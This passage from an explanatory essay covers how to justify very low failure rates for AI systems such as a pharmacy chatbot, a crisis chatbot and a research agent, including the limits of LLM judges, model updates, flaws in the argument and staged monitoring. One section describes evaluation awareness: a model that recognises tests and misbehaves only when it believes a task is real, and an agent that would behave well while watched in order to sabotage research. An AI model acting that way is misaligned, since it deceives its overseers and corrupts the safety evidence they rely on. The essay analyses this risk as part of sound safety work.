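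Some inputs lie outside the scope of the safety case. Kläs and colleagues recommend assuming that the system fails on all of them, because nobody can test a representative sample of unforeseen inputs. In their example, 1 image in 2,000 comes from outside German public roads, the system's intended area, and assuming failure on these images uses up a quarter of the permitted failures. Under a stricter limit, the same assumption uses up a larger share. If 1 in 10,000 of the pharmacy's questions were in a language it hadn't tested, the assumed failures on those questions alone would be ten times a limit of 1 in 100,000. The pharmacy would do better to detect the language and pass such customers to a member of staff. Kläs and colleagues similarly suggest using satellite positioning to detect when the car has left Germany.

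### Whether the judge can recognise a failure

Reading 300,000 conversations by hand is impractical, so developers use a language model to judge them. Even if the judge for the crisis chatbot were wrong about only 1 conversation in 1,000, an excellent result, its error rate would still be 100 times the limit it is supposed to check.

If the chatbot fails once in 300,000 conversations, the test should contain one real failure. If the judge's errors are all false alarms, it will also flag about 300 good conversations. A company that counted every flag as a failure would measure a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 and reject a chatbot that fails a third as often as the limit allows. A person can easily correct this by reading the 300 flagged conversations, which takes a day or two.

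Failures that the judge overlooks are much more serious, because nobody rereads the conversations it has passed. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label in the test data hides a failure, and they add the rate of wrong labels to the measured failure rate. If 1 in 1,000 of the stop-sign images has a wrong label, the component must miss fewer than 64 signs instead of fewer than 149. By the same reasoning, the crisis chatbot's developer could not show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with this judge, however many clean trials it ran.

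The developer can avoid this worst case by measuring how many real failures the judge catches. For example, it could plant 500 bad replies among the good ones. If the judge catches 490, then with 95% confidence it misses no more than about 3.4% of such failures, and the developer can make up for that by raising the number of clean trials from 300,000 to about 311,000. If the judge caught only half, the developer would need 600,000 clean trials.

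This works only if the planted failures resemble the ones the chatbot produces, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. A judge built on a similar model may make the same errors as the chatbot and so approve the replies it gets wrong. The pharmacy could also make the simpler mistake of using the same program to filter the chatbot's replies and to judge them. Every wrong dose that got past the filter would then get past the judge, and the test would find no failures however dangerous the chatbot was.

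Having people check a sample of the conversations the judge passed gives only a loose limit on how many failures it missed. If they read 3,000 and find no failures, they have shown only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 contains one. To show 1 in 100,000, they would have to read 300,000, which is the work the judge was meant to save. The audit of the Ash chatbot had this gap. Running the judge several times on each conversation, as the researchers did, corrects random errors but not a misunderstanding that recurs every time.

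### A model that keeps changing

A failure-free record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Developers retrain models, rewrite instructions, adjust filters and connect new tools, and a company that rents a model from a supplier may not learn of every change. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

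Frequent updates can make this impossible for a small service. The original pharmacy sends 2 million replies a year, or about 167,000 a month. If it updates its chatbot monthly, no version will reach 300,000 replies in real use. The international chain sends that many in under two hours, but it would need 18 months to send the 3 billion required for a limit of one in a billion.

Developers can repeat an automated test on every new version, which is practical for limits around 1 in 100,000 if the automated judge is accurate enough. They can also argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one and carry over part of the old version's record. Salako and Zhao cite several studies that use conservative Bayesian inference for such arguments. This argument is convincing for a change to the colour of a web page but much weaker for a retrained model, because nobody can yet trace how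 retraining affects each of the model's answers.

### A model that can tell it is being tested

A language model, unlike a valve, may detect signs that a conversation is a test, such as an artificial scenario or an unusually tidy set of files, and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of test tasks as tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 of the tasks it takes to be real. The measured rate will be 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low. More tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. A falling rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. When OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming in their tests, the model could in principle have become better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both.

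Evaluation awareness threatens safety cases about sabotage much more than those about wrong doses. An agent trying to sabotage research would have a strong reason to behave well while people were watching. A chatbot that gives a wrong dose because it misread a label has no reason to read more carefully during a test, though it may still answer differently if test questions are tidier than real ones.

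Replaying real conversations should make a test harder for the model to recognise, because they contain fewer signs of testing, although simulated tools can still reveal the test. The blocking thresholds in OpenAI's training guidelines depend on being able to measure how often a model recognises a test, but a model may act on a suspicion it doesn't mention.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

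Each of these assumptions could fail without anyone noticing, and so could a calculation or a claim elsewhere in the safety case. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explain why this matters most for very small probabilities. Their main example is the claim that a particle accelerator could not destroy the Earth. The probability of a disaster has two parts:

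P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety case gives a 1 in 1 billion chance that an agent will cause a catastrophe this year. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe would then be 1 in 10,000. The possible flaw adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million, so the total risk is about 100 times the stated figure. Lowering the stated figure to 1 in 1 trillion would barely reduce the total, because nearly all of the risk comes from the possible flaw.

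The same possibility hardly matters for a modest limit. If the safety case puts the failure rate at 1 in 100,000 and the same flaw would raise it to 1 in 10,000, allowing for the flaw increases the estimate by about 1%. A claim of 1 in 100,000 can therefore be roughly right despite the possible flaw, while a claim of one in a billion is credible only if the argument behind it is extremely reliable.

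The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is the hardest number to supply. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about mathematical proofs that a program is correct. If we discover an error in the proof, we still don't know whether the program fails constantly or hardly ever. A developer can reduce the chance of an undetected flaw by having a second team build a separate argument, but two arguments that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed don't give a one in a million chance that both are. When several teams independently wrote the same program in experiments, the versions failed together more often than chance would predict, partly because some problems are hard for everyone. Two teams of safety engineers can likewise overlook the same danger because it is hard to spot.

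### Releasing in stages and monitoring in use

The evidence that depends least on these assumptions comes from real use. Real users supply the true operational profile, the model is the current version, and there is no test for it to recognise. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra and Paddock suggest that accurately measuring the safety of automated cars may be impossible until a great many of them are on the road, so they want regulations that can change as the evidence comes in.

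A staged release limits how much harm people suffer while the developer collects this evidence. If the crisis chatbot handles 10,000 conversations without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the limit. If the company then expands to 100,000 conversations, it should expect at most about 30 failures and, with *q* at 1 in 1,000, 0.03 serious harms. If those conversations also pass without a failure, the company can expand to a million and again expect at most about 30 failures, and the same holds for each further tenfold expansion after a stage with no failures.

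Accepting 30 failures to learn the true rate may be tolerable when each failure is a missed crisis line, but the same schedule would risk 30 catastrophes at each stage if every failure were catastrophic.

After release, monitoring can reveal a change in the failure rate. At its limit, the crisis chatbot fails about twice a week. If an update made it ten times worse, there would be about 19 failures in the following week, and the company could withdraw the update after an expected 0.02 harms. By contrast, an agent might carry out a million tasks a year with a limit of one catastrophe per billion tasks. If an update made it 1,000 times worse, it would cause about one catastrophe a year, and the first sign of the problem would probably be a catastrophe.

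Monitoring still needs a judge, and one that wrongly flags 1 conversation in 1,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms a year for the crisis chatbot, or 27 a day, which a small team could read. Without further checks, failures that the judge misses will come to light only if users complain, and someone in a crisis who never saw a crisis line is unlikely to report its absence. If a pharmacy customer overdosed after following two replies that were each correct, the pharmacy would not find out unless a doctor asked what she had read. Follow-up surveys and links to health records can find some of these cases.

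For rare catastrophes, a developer can monitor more frequent events that might lead to one. The pharmacy's filter stops an excessive dose about once in every 500 replies, so the pharmacy would see a sudden rise in that number before any customer received a wrong dose. The company with the research agent could count attempts to open files that the agent doesn't need. This works only for catastrophes that build up through steps someone has thought to count. Littlewood and Strigini note that America's Bell telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until the large outage of January 15, 1990.
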